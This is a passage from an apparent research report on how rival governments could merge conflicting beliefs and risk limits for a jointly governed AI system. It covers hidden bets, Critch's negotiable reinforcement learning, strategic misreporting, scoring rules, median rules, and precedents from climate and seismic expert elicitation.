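In Mongin's example, a poor country with old traditions considers a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to end the traditional way of life, and they welcome that. The others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to fund it. He argues that anyone deciding for the group needs a reason, and the only reasons available here contradict each other. He doesn't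 conclude that the organisation should oppose the bridge.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give the example of two gentlemen about to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both therefore prefer to fight, though their beliefs about who will win cannot both be right. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, two people who have different probabilities and rank at least one pair of outcomes in opposite orders agree spuriously in this way on infinitely many choices.

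One could object that a treaty is different because the governments have consented to it. Mongin separates the principle that unanimous preferences should count from the principle of democratic sovereignty, under which a decision is legitimate because the people made it. If A and B knowingly sign a bet, it's hard to say that anyone wronged them. But they may not recognise a bet inside a policy that a machine found by search, and their citizens, who would bear the losses, may not have agreed to it.

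Governments can also agree spuriously about safety. In the earlier example, both accepted the grid controller, A because it trusted the operators and B because it trusted the automatic protection. Each may be wrong about the part it trusted.

### Ways to exclude the bets

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would have the body follow the parties' shared preference only when they all agree on the probability of every outcome of the options they are comparing. A policy that depends on a public random number could qualify, but the river bet doesn't. This weaker condition holds exactly when the body's utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities and its probability is a weighted sum of their probabilities. To see why it constrains probabilities, suppose that all the parties give some event a 50% chance. Each is then indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if it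 doesn't. The body must be indifferent too, so it also gives the event a 50% chance. The rest of the proof extends this to other probabilities.

With equal weights, the body rejects the river bet. However, the result is a linear pool, so A would again have to act on a 1.0% probability of serious harm when it believes the probability is 1.7%.

Agreement on probabilities isn't always trustworthy either. Mongin imagines an urn in which nearly all the balls are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Suppose 1% of the balls are white and both people say that the total number of white balls drawn is almost certainly odd. Each would say this only after drawing a white ball and assuming that the other person drew a black one. So both drew white, and the total is even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly objects that the restricted condition can bind the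 body to a shared preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) takes a less demanding approach. It keeps the ordinary requirement that everyone involved prefers the new option under their own beliefs, and adds that there must be a single belief under which they would all prefer it, even if nobody holds that belief. The river bet fails the second requirement because A gains only if the probability of a dry summer is above about 54.5%, while B gains only if it is below about 45.5%.

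Their test still allows many deals between people who disagree. In one example, a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own $1 million. An investor who thinks the chance is only 30% puts up the money for half the profit. Both would accept the deal whether the chance was 90% or 30%, so it lets them share a risk and does not depend on one of them being wrong.

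The test needs only the parties' payoffs, which suits rivals who don't trust each other's stated beliefs. The solver could attach a suitable shared belief to each policy it proposes, and each government could check the arithmetic. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that when no such belief exists, there is some set of weights under which the parties' combined utility doesn't rise in any state of the world. For the river bet, equal weights work, because the total is −2 in both kinds of summer.

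A useful policy could still contain a hidden bet. If a solver combines the river bet with the sharing plan, A gets 15 in a dry summer and −7 in a wet one, and B gets the reverse. At a 50% chance of a dry summer, both expect 4, so the package passes when the alternative is no agreement. It fails only when compared with the sharing plan alone. The governments would therefore have to test each policy against similar policies without the suspected bet, as well as against no treaty.

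The test is also sensitive to far-fetched possibilities. If the modellers add a state in which the bet brings both governments enormous benefits, a shared belief that gives this state enough probability will justify the bet, even if both governments consider the state impossible. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler acknowledge this problem but prefer not to limit the test to beliefs that lie between the parties' own, reasoning that if some parties are wrong, all of them may be.

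Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, do impose that limit. They call an outcome *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under every mixture of the parties' beliefs, some alternative would be better for everyone. These mixtures are the convex hull used earlier to merge beliefs. If the governments can pay each other, the river bet is inefficient, because they could cancel it and divide the 2 they save.

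In Brunnermeier and colleagues' example, two economists bet $100 on whether a pillow has a natural or an artificial filling. Each is 90% sure of winning, but they have to cut the pillow open to find out and split the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expects to gain $55, but together they are certain to lose $50.

Their criterion is weaker against bets that only transfer money. If the river bet paid the winner 10 and cost the loser 10, and both governments cared only about average gains, it would count as efficient under every belief, though it would still fail the no-betting test. The criterion also leaves some outcomes unclassified. And because the better alternative may differ from one belief to another, a solver could show that its policy is inefficient without identifying a replacement.

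A stricter proposal, which Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler attribute to Gayer, requires every party to gain under every party's beliefs. The river bet fails because A would lose 9.8 under B's forecast, but the start-up passes. The rule closely resembles the safety test, in which the limit has to hold under each government's distributions, and it may be the easiest to explain to a parliament. But it would reject some good policies, since one government with strange beliefs could make any benefit look like a loss.

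### Sets of beliefs

These rules mostly assume that each party has one probability distribution. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014; published in 2016 as *Robust Social Decisions*) allow each party a set of distributions, and ask the body to follow only preferences that hold under every distribution in each party's set.

This makes compromise possible when the sets overlap. Suppose A puts the probability of a dry summer between 40% and 90%, and B puts it between 10% and 60%. If A accepts a policy under every probability in its range, A gains at 50%. The same is true of B, so a body that uses 50% never rejects a policy that both governments accept under every probability in their ranges. A body that used 30% would reject some of these policies. For example, A would accept a bet on a dry summer at odds that are fair at 39%, since it gains at 40% and above, but the body would expect A to lose.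 As long as each government's interests count, the body's beliefs must lie where the sets overlap. If the governments are sure of 90% and 10%, there is no overlap and the impossibility returns.

The overlap would be a dangerous basis for a safety proof, because it leaves out the high probabilities of harm that worry A. The treaty could instead check the safety limit against every distribution in either party's set, and use the overlap only to compare the benefits of policies.

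*Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) gives society a set that contains only weighted averages of its members' beliefs. Society then accepts whatever its members agree on and adds no uncertainty beyond their disagreement. The paper also covers societies whose sets include every member's beliefs, as the convex hull does. With equal weights on the two governments' interests, the river bet is worth −2 under every weighted average of their beliefs, so society rejects it without deciding who is right about the weather.

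### Influence that follows predictions

All these remedies rule out some policies that every party wants. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) kept the ordinary Pareto condition and worked out what happens when an AI system acts for the parties over many steps. He was thinking partly of rival nations, which might otherwise race to build separate systems.

If the system may choose between policies at random, a Pareto-optimal policy again maximises a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities:

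w × E_A(U_A) + (1 − w) × E_B(U_B)

for some weight w between 0 and 1, where E_A(U_A) is A's utility as A's own beliefs predict it. Now let h be everything the system has observed by some point. Let a(h) and b(h) be the probabilities that A's and B's models gave to those observations, given the system's actions. A's expected utility is an average over the possible histories:

E_A(U_A) = Σ a(h) E_A(U_A | h)

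and B's has the same form. What the system does after one history affects only the terms for that history. After observing h, it must therefore maximise

w × a(h) × E_A(U_A | h) + (1 − w) × b(h) × E_B(U_B | h)

In effect, A's weight has become

w × a(h) / (w × a(h) + (1 − w) × b(h))

Raiffa's formula for revising the weights in a linear pool looks the same, but the weight in that formula determines how much A's beliefs count, while the weight here determines how much the system prioritizes A's interests.

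Suppose the governments start with equal weights, and the system observes something that A thought 80% likely and B thought 20% likely. A's weight rises to 0.80. After a second such observation it is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94, and after a third it is about 0.98. If A and B always make the same predictions, the weights never change, and the system follows Harsanyi's formula.

Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's camera will show a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that it will show a green one. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 27. An even split gives each 20. Critch proved that a robot that puts fixed weights on their expected utilities can't give both an expected 27. If Alice's weight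 is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake evenly. Outside that range, one of them expects 20 or less.

The robot is settling a bet, and a system that managed the river this way would do the same. Once a dry summer arrives, A's weight is 0.9, and the system values sending A the water at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12, or 7.8. Critch observes that a policy is Pareto optimal only if it settles every bet that both parties would like to make. His result is therefore full of the spurious agreement that Mongin objects to.

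The system avoids the impossibility results by behaving like an agent that is unsure which of two hypotheses is true. In one, A's model is correct and A's goals are the ones that matter. In the other, the same holds for B's model and goals. Critch calls this link between the facts and the goals a fiction. Mongin's theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which state of the world is true.

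Small differences in forecasting are enough to shift control. Suppose A gives a certain sensor reading a 52% chance each time and B gives it 48%. If the reading occurs 520 times in a thousand observations, A's weight rises from 50% to about 96%. The reading could be something as mundane as river temperature, and an AI system might make a thousand such observations in a day. A government could lose most of its say over the system's goals because its hydrologists were slightly worse at predicting water temperature.

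The derivation assumes that each party has a single distribution, and that the parties know each other's beliefs and no longer want to revise their own. Critch calls the second assumption critical. If A suspects that B has secret reports, A would rather read them than bet against them, and Critch suggests that A might give up some of its weight to do so. With credal sets, even the updated weights may be uncertain. If the parties start with equal weights, and A gives an observation a probability of 70% to 90% while B gives it 10% to 30%, A's updated weight could be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9. The parties would need another rule to choose a figure.

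### An experiment with a losing party

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* and tested it on a grid representing a frozen lake. The first party wanted the agent to reach one goal and believed its moves always succeeded. The second wanted it to reach another goal and believed each move had a 20% chance of failing.

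When moves always succeeded, the agent started towards the second party's goal, then turned towards the first party's goal after eight successful moves in a row. The second party's model gave such a run a probability of about 17%, and the first party's gave it 100%, so the first party's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's. When the researchers put the agent in a world where moves could fail, its first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. A government with an overconfident model could likewise lose all its influence on the agent's decisions because of one faulty reading.

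Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing party's expected reward at each point by running 100 simulations from there under that party's own model. The second party expected to do well until the agent turned, after which its expected reward fell sharply. In the world where moves failed, the first party immediately stopped expecting to do well. They warn that parties in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

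### Would a state sign, and would it stay?

A government confident in its own model would find the terms attractive. In the 80% and 20% example, A expects its weight after one observation to be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68% on average. If B gives the opposite observation 80%, B also expects its own weight to be 68%. The two weights must add up to 100%, so at least one government is too optimistic. A government that suspects its model may be wrong would see that the terms put its influence at risk.

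Keeping the losing government in the treaty is harder. Suppose the system divides 100 units of output a year in proportion to the weights, which is the best division if each government's utility is the logarithm of its share. Either government could leave and get 30 a year on its own. At the start each gets 50, but after one observation in A's favour, B gets 20 and would do better by leaving. Critch lists outside options among the problems his result leaves unsolved, mainly because they affect which policy the parties would choose at the start, but they matter just as much after the weights have moved.

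A minimum weight of 30% for each government would remove B's reason to leave. For a single observation, the minimum only slightly reduces the deal's value to each government. By its own beliefs, each values the unrestricted deal as highly as a guaranteed 60.6 units, the deal with the minimum as highly as 59.1, and a fixed even split as highly as 50. Over many observations, the minimum appears to reduce the deal's value much more, because each government expects to end up with nearly all the output without it. They can't both be right, so much of that apparent loss is illusory.

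The governments could instead design the system so that the loser cannot withdraw or switch it off. That would make the bet binding, but it would also stop B from intervening just when B thinks the system is going wrong. A government would be foolish to accept this, because the system's safety depends on models that may be mistaken.

Shifting weights could also undermine the safety proof. B's certificate limits the probability that B assigns to serious harm over the whole run. B thinks there is only a 0.8% chance of three observations in a row that it considers 20% likely each. After those observations, the system could take an action that B considers certain to cause serious harm, and this would use up only 0.8 points of B's 1.5% allowance. A might consider the same action safe, and by then A has 98% of the weight. The system could therefore do what B signed the treaty to prevent while the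 certificate remained valid.

To avoid this, the treaty could require every action to meet the limit under each party's updated beliefs at the time. B would then keep a veto over dangerous actions even after losing most of its influence over the system's goals. A would object that B's model had just predicted badly, and the rule might sometimes shut down a useful system, as in the example of the monitor whose readings the governments interpret in opposite ways. But B has much more reason to sign the treaty if poor forecasts can reduce only its share of the benefits and not its protection from harm.

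## Incentives to misreport beliefs and risk limits

The merging and bargaining rules described so far treat each government's report as honest. But a government that knows how the treaty body will use its report can choose whichever report leads to the result it wants. A might exaggerate the danger because it thinks B underrates it, because B would profit more from the joint system, or because it hopes to be paid to drop its objection.

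### How to game each merging rule

If A and B honestly report risks of 1.7% and 0.3%, an equally weighted linear pool gives 1.0%, and the system passes the 1.5% limit. If A reports 3% instead, the average is 1.65% and the system fails. B can bring the average down to exactly 1.5% by reporting 0%, but it can go no lower, while A can report up to 100%. Averaging the two governments' sets has the same weakness, because A can block the system by raising its upper figure from 1.9% to anything above 2.2%.

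With the geometric pool, which favours the optimist, A would have to report more than about 7.2% to block the system. If B responded by reporting 0.01%, A would need about 70%. If B reports zero, the pooled probability is zero unless A claims that harm is certain.

In *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024) worked out where such a contest ends under linear pooling. In their example, two people share a goal and must divide a fund between two possible states of the world. The best division matches the probabilities of the states, so each person wants the pooled probability to equal their own. For A and B, the contest ends with B reporting 0%, A reporting 3.4% and the pool at 1.7%, which is what A believes. The reports differ by 3.4 percentage points, while the true beliefs differ by 1.4.

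When n parties report strategically, the average of their reports is the median of their true beliefs and the fixed values 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. If twenty governments all put the risk below 5%, this median is the highest of their beliefs. So for rare harms, an average of strategic reports can equal the upper probability of the convex hull. This assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and that each wants the average to be close to its own belief. A government that only wants to stop the system can report 100%.

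No other pooling rule solves the problem in general. Dietrich and List (2023), in *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, call a rule manipulable if a party can move the collective probability of some event towards its own by misreporting. They prove that when the parties assign probabilities to more than just one event and its opposite, every rule that preserves unanimous beliefs is manipulable unless one party dictates the result. A non-manipulable rule must satisfy eventwise independence, because otherwise a party could shift the result for one event by changing what it reports about another. Only linear pools satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity, and a party with part of the weight in a linear pool can move the result towards its own belief by exaggerating.

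Dietrich and List find it somewhat reassuring that people don't always manipulate when they can. People may not know what the others will report, may be unable to work out the best lie, or may prefer to be honest. This is less reassuring for rival governments, because they have intelligence services and large modelling teams.

Using the intersection of the parties' sets rewards false precision. If B's honest range were 0.1% to 1.7%, its overlap with A's range would reach 1.7% and the system would fail, but B could make it pass by claiming to have ruled out everything above 1.4%. A can also misreport. If B reports its usual range of 0.1% to 0.8%, A can leave out its own optimistic distributions and report 0.9% to 1.9%. The overlap is then empty, and if the treaty falls back on the hull, the system fails.

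Under the hull, a party can block a system by adding one invented distribution to its report. Suppose new safeguards have lowered A's honest range to between 0.3% and 1.2%, and the system would pass. If A adds a distribution that puts harm at 5%, the upper probability of harm becomes 5%, and nothing B reports can lower it.

But under the hull, a government has no reason to lie if it wants to deploy systems exactly when its own beliefs show that they meet the limit. If its honest upper probability is too high, an honest report already blocks the system. If not, exaggerating would block a system it wants. If the treaty requires unanimity, the false distribution adds little to A's power, because any signatory could block a system openly. But it lets A present a refusal as a scientific finding, and A can do this for every licence.

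### Lies in the bargain

Under the Nash bargaining solution, a government can gain by overstating what it would get without a treaty. In the earlier example, if A convinces the treaty body that racing is worth 0.3 to it instead of 0, the share x of tasks that the joint system may do rises from 0.58 to 0.69. But if A claims too much, B may reject the treaty.

B can gain by lying about its utility. If B pretends that every task bothers it equally, it reports a utility of 1 − x instead of 1 − x². The rule then maximises x(1 − x) and picks x = 0.5, which raises B's true payoff from 0.67 to 0.75.

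A party can gain by understating its aversion to risk, because Nash's rule gives worse terms to a more risk-averse party, meaning one whose utility function curves more sharply. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) summarises the research on such lies. When two parties are dividing one good and neither can credibly claim to enjoy risk, each does best to claim a straight-line utility function, whatever the other claims. Yakar Kannai showed this in 1977, as did *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979). If both parties do this, they split the good equally.

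With several goods, the parties can also misstate which ones they want, and no single lie is always best. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, found that one possible outcome is still the division the parties would reach by trading at market prices from equal budgets, given what they truly want. Kıbrıs extended this to goods that everyone shares, as A and B would share the safety of a joint system. With shared goods, however, lying under some bargaining rules can lead to an outcome that could be changed to make one party better off without making anyone worse off.

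Simpler reports don't remove the incentive to lie. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) studies parties who can report only whether they like each item, and gives a case in which a lie raises one party's utility from 0.5 to 0.55 under the Nash bargaining solution. A theorem by Bahel and Sprumont, which Chambers and colleagues cite, covers parties who can misstate both their beliefs and their goals. It implies that a rule that respects unanimity and never rewards lying must let one party decide what happens in each state of the world.

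### Paying for honest probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* pays or fines a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens, in such a way that no lie has a better expected result than the truth. It is *strictly* proper if every lie has a worse one. For example, someone who reports a probability r of harm could pay a fine of (1 − r)² if harm occurs and r² if it doesn't. If the forecaster's true probability is p, the expected fine is

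p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when r = p. A lie therefore costs (r − p)² on average.

For rare events, the expected penalty for misreporting is tiny. If A reports 3% instead of 1.7%, its expected penalty rises by 0.013², or 0.000169, of the fine for a completely wrong forecast. Even if that fine were 1,000 million, A would expect to lose only 169,000 by lying to block the system.

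*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies forecasters who care about the decision their forecast informs as well as their score. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can restore honesty by setting a payment that, together with the forecaster's gain from the decision, adds up to a proper score. This requires knowing how much the forecaster gains. If the mayor has only a rough idea, the payments can limit the lie but can't rule it out. A government would have a reason to misstate its gain as well as its forecast.

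Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, suggest raising the approval threshold to offset the exaggeration it invites. Suppose a body wants to approve projects with at least a 50% chance of success, and approval is worth 4% of the maximum fine to the applicant. Under the squared-error rule, an applicant who believes the chance is 50% raises their expected fine by exactly that 4% if they claim 70%. The body should therefore approve only reports of 70% or more, because reaching that threshold is worthwhile only for applicants who believe their chance is better than 50%.

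This correction doesn't work at the treaty's limit, because B needs a 98.5% chance of avoiding harm and can claim at most 100%. Claiming 100% when the truth is 98.5% raises B's expected fine by 0.015² of the maximum fine. The maximum would therefore have to be at least 4,444 times what approval is worth to B, or about 444 billion if approval is worth 100 million. A logarithmic score avoids this problem only by imposing an unlimited fine on anyone who was certain and wrong.

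Exaggerating danger is even harder to punish. If A's report blocks a system, nobody learns whether the system would have caused harm. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) explains that a strictly proper scoring rule can't score forecasts about options the decision-maker rejects. The standard remedy, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) also discusses, is to give every option some chance of being chosen. The treaty body would then sometimes have to deploy a system it had judged too dangerous.

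*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids random decisions by making forecasters compete, so that one gains whatever the other loses. This removes their incentive to influence which option the decision-maker chooses. The method worked in a small simulated environment. It suits hired forecasters who care only about their scores, but A and B care about the decision itself.

### Why sets are harder to score

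Scoring rules for single probabilities don't carry over to credal sets. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh and colleagues define a scoring rule for credal sets as proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other under every distribution in the forecaster's set. They prove that any such rule gives every forecast the same score, so none is strictly proper.

Suppose A honestly reports that the probability of harm is between 0.5% and 1.9%. One of A's distributions puts it at 1%, and under that distribution the range must score at least as well as the report "exactly 1%". But a forecaster who believes exactly 1% must do at least as well by saying so as by reporting the range, so the two reports have the same expected score at 1%. By the same argument, professing total ignorance ("anywhere from 0 to 100%") always has the same expected score as reporting the exact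 probability.

Singh and colleagues avoid this by having the decision-maker partly disclose how it will use the forecaster's set. The forecaster receives a fixed fee plus a share of whatever the decision-maker gains. If the decision-maker announced one exact rule, the forecaster could report only part of its set without losing anything. For instance, if the body always used the worst case, A would need to report only 1.9%. The decision-maker therefore announces a range of possible rules and picks one at random after the forecaster has reported. Each rule mixes the extreme distributions in the set with different weights, and because any of these weights might be picked, the forecaster does best to report the whole set.

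A treaty would have trouble meeting the assumptions:

- A must judge its own prospects with the same weights the body draws, although a cautious government might look only at its worst case.
- Each distribution must have its own best action, so that the actions reveal the set. A yes-or-no licence can't do this, because the answer is the same at 1.6% as at 1.9%.
- A must have no interest in the decision beyond its share of the gains.
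- The body must sometimes act on the optimistic end of A's range, whereas the safety test always uses the pessimistic end.

*Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) offers another method for people who judge bets by their worst case. The body lets A divide a stake between a bet on harm and a bet against it, and varies the odds. If the odds correspond to a probability inside A's range, such as 1%, A hedges by splitting the stake. If they correspond to 3%, which is above its range, A bets everything on no harm. The odds at which A stops splitting the stake reveal the ends of its range. But A must still care only about the bets, and somebody must be able to settle them.

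### Safeguards without outcomes

All these payments depend on observing outcomes. The governments would need hundreds of deployments, and would have to live through several catastrophes, to distinguish a 1.7% risk from a 3% risk by counting. They could score forecasts of near misses instead, but A could be honest about near misses and still lie about how often they lead to catastrophe.

Fines have the same weakness. If deployment is worth 100 million to B, a fine of about 6.7 billion for serious harm would deter B from deploying a system it considers more than 1.5% likely to cause such harm. But if B could never pay more than 1 billion, it would accept a risk of up to 10%. After a large enough catastrophe, nobody may be left to collect the fine. No event would trigger a fine for a false alarm by A. The treaty could charge A for every objection, but the charge would also apply to honest objections,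 and a rich government could afford to object more often.

Penalties work better for harms that show up in tests. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) designs an entry fee and a set of licences whose value depends on test results, so that only companies that comply with the rules expect to recover the fee. It proves that this is possible exactly when the distributions of test results that break the rules form a credal set. Separate limits on each hazard can fail this condition. Suppose the rules limit grid failures and financial crashes to 1% each. One system causes grid failures 1.5% of the time and no crashes, and another does the reverse. Both break the rules, but an operator who sends half the work to each has a rate of 0.75% for both hazards and passes. A single limit on total harm prevents this, provided that a system exactly at the limit counts as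 failing.

*Median rules* work without payments or observed outcomes. As with the median risk limit, a government above the median can't raise it by exaggerating, and one below can't lower it, so a government that wants the result as close as possible to its own belief can't gain by lying. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that every rule that has this property and treats all parties alike takes the median of the reports and some fixed "phantom" votes. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) gives a similar result for dividing a budget between two uses. Taking the highest report, which gives the hull's upper probability, is also one of Moulin's rules, with one phantom vote at 0 and all the others at 100%.

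*Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021) extends medians to harms of increasing severity. The method is intended for events such as volcanic eruptions and climate change, which are too distant or too destructive for payments to work. The treaty body could take the median probability of more than 100 deaths, then of more than 10,000, and so on. Each government's probabilities fall as the threshold rises, so the medians also fall and form a coherent distribution.

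Taking medians is a problem when harms have no natural order. If three governments are each certain of a different cause of disaster, the median probability of every cause is zero. Dietrich and List suggest taking medians only for a few basic facts and calculating everything else by assuming those facts are independent. But governments may disagree about whether two safeguards are independent, and they could still manipulate the calculated risk.

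The ordinary median also overrules the minority, as it does when governments use it to set the limit. With only two signatories, the median needs at least one phantom vote, and the choice of that vote could decide the result. Groups can also cheat, because three allies out of five can move the median wherever they like. *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging* (2011), which studies beliefs stated in formal logic, suggests that protecting against groups would be very hard, because even a single liar can manipulate many merging methods.

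The treaty could require evidence for every distribution. A would have to supply a model that others can run, explain how harm happens 5% of the time, and show that the model fits the record of past incidents. If the model predicts forty near misses a year and there were two, the others can reject it. The same requirement should apply to B when it rules something out. But a clever liar will invent a danger that gives no warning, and many honest worries about powerful AI are also about dangers that give no warning. A strict requirement would exclude both.

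Independent modellers would have less reason to lie, and the governments could pay them according to how accurately they forecast ordinary incidents, which would also encourage them to do the work. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) notes that when forecasters share a common prior, the better informed expect higher scores under proper scoring rules. But each government will try to appoint experts who already agree with it. Laraki and Varloot mention that the US Food and Drug Administration follows its advisory committees about 70% of the time, and that conflicts of interest on those committees have caused several controversies. Modellers can make lying harder, but A still has no reason to sign if their figures don't persuade it.

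### Strategic pessimism and honest caution

A government that fears a 5% risk and one that only pretends to can submit identical reports. Lovén and Tarkoma's impossibility result covers such lies, which look exactly like an honest report from someone with different beliefs. An extreme report does not prove bad faith either. In the contest that Chambers and colleagues describe, A doubles its figure to defend an opinion it sincerely holds.

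Comparing what a government says in different places is more promising. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (2026) models people who report opinions on several networks, knowing that a platform will combine them. In this model, inconsistency between a person's reports is a clue to how much they influence the result. The treaty body could compare A's model of the joint system with the models A uses to license its own, and compare A's claims in different parts of the negotiation. To block the joint system, A must say that such systems are dangerous, but it can improve its bargaining position by saying that racing to build one alone would be fairly safe. Inconsistency is weak evidence of lying, however, because ministries within an honest government often disagree, and a government that lies carefully will keep its claims consistent.

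The body could also ask A, before any tests, which results would bring its upper probability below 1.5%. A government with a sincere worry can often answer, but one that wants to keep its veto has a reason to name tests that nobody can carry out. However, if A fears a harm that gives no warning, it may honestly reply that no affordable test would reassure it.

If A's risk limit was not supposed to be open to bargaining, an objection looks strategic when A drops it after B offers money, with no change to the system or the evidence, but sincere when A drops it after engineers fix the stated fault. A pattern over many licences might be convincing, but outsiders probably couldn't tell from a single case. A's own officials might not know either, because people told to look for dangers in a rival's favourite project will usually find some, and may come to believe in them.

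## Earlier cases of merged expert beliefs and jointly accepted models

Rival governments have not yet merged their beliefs about an AI system, so the nearest precedents come from other fields. Climate scientists have merged probability ranges for unprecedented disasters, nuclear regulators make power companies merge rival earthquake models, and diplomats have used shared computer models in talks on acid rain and seabed mining.

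### Climate tipping points

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked experts about five large changes that a small amount of extra warming might set off. These were the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, the break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest, the collapse of a system of Atlantic currents and a shift towards lasting El Niño conditions. Fifty-two experts took part in 2005 and 2006, and 43 of them gave probabilities. For each change they chose to comment on, they gave a lower and an upper probability that warming would trigger it, under three scenarios that ran to 2200. A third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 100%.

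Kriegler and colleagues tried several merging rules, including the geometric pool and a proposal by Nau, and chose weighted averages of the lower and upper probabilities because outliers affected them least. For each change, they used only the experts who counted it among their strongest subjects. They had no forecasting records to base weights on and doubted that equal weights were justified, so they also let each expert's weight vary between zero and twice the equal share. They then calculated the probability that warming would trigger at least one of the five changes, taking into account the experts' views on how one change affects another.

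| Warming above the level in 2000 | Lower probability, equal weights | Lower probability, varying weights |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2°C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4°C | 36% | 16% |
| More than 4°C | 69% | 56% |

The upper probability was about 100% everywhere except under low warming with equal weights, where it was 86%.

These figures are mainly useful for showing that warming is dangerous. If a government would tolerate at most a 50% chance of triggering one of the changes, warming of more than 4°C would exceed that limit even on cautious assumptions. Certifying safety requires a low upper probability, which the experts did not provide. If AI experts were equally candid about their uncertainty, no powerful system would meet a 1.5% limit without much better evidence.

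In a treaty, the effect of varying the weights would depend on the number of signatories. With two governments, each weight can be anything from 0 to 100%, so the merged range is that of the convex hull. With twenty, the upper end is the average of the ten highest upper probabilities. If A says 1.9% and the other nineteen say 0.8%, the result is 0.91% and the system passes. Seven governments would have to say 1.9% to stop it. The rule prevents one stubborn signatory from blocking every system, but it also overrules A even when its worry is well founded.

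Nobody had to accept the climate figures that Kriegler and colleagues compiled. They published the individual estimates without the experts' names, and participants could revise their answers after seeing the compiled results. Basili and Crudu, in *Aggregation of Experts Opinions and the Assessment of Tipping Points*, later merged the same ranges using a different rule, based on the Steiner point, a kind of centre of a convex set. Academics don't have to settle on one rule, but a treaty body must, and each government will work out which rule favours it.

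The experts were also volunteers, and the most worried may have been the most willing to take part. Asking about a disaster can itself make it seem more likely. Kriegler and colleagues argue that ranges reduce this second bias, since experts could express concern with a high upper probability and doubt with a lower probability of zero. The lower probability was zero in 71% of cases for low warming and 10% for high warming.

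Some experts declined to give a probability because they didn't consider the change dangerous. One thought Greenland's ice would take at least 600 years to melt and considered that too slow to count as dangerous. The researchers could leave that answer out of the calculation, but negotiators who need B's signature on a treaty can't leave out B's answer if B rejects the definition of harm.

### Earthquake models for nuclear power plants

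In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States reached significantly different results, although both relied on experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better method. The committee published its guidelines in 1997, and the NRC issued a newer version, *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, in 2018.

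In a SSHAC study, a team of scientists called integrators collects all the relevant data and models. Other scientists, called proponents, defend the models they favour against criticism at a workshop. The integrators then build a combined model, usually a logic tree in which each branch is an alternative assumption with a weight. Calculating the hazard along every branch gives a range of estimates and a weighted average. That average is a linear pool, but the integrators, not the proponents, choose the weights.

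Under the guidelines, the integrators must leave out any model they consider indefensible, rather than keep it at a low weight just to seem inclusive. They can also add their own models if the published ones cover too narrow a range. The convex hull, by contrast, includes every party's distributions, however weak the case for them. A and B would both be proponents, and they would have to find integrators whom both trusted to throw out part of their models.

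According to the guidelines, no numerical test can prove that the integrators have represented the evidence properly. Independent reviewers provide assurance by following the study from the start and writing a final letter confirming that the team considered the relevant models and justified its choices. A safety proof would still need a similar judgement about its world model.

The NRC also warns about *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to an initial estimate. It advises integrators not to write up their preliminary models in detail, because doing so may make them reluctant to change the models later. Governments that have announced a figure in public would probably be even more reluctant to change it.

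The NRC accepts SSHAC studies as a way to follow its guidance on earthquake hazard. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, it asked the operators of every active commercial reactor in the United States to reassess the hazards to their reactors, and they did so with studies at the third of SSHAC's four levels of effort. Switzerland requires the fourth and most demanding level.

### The Swiss dispute

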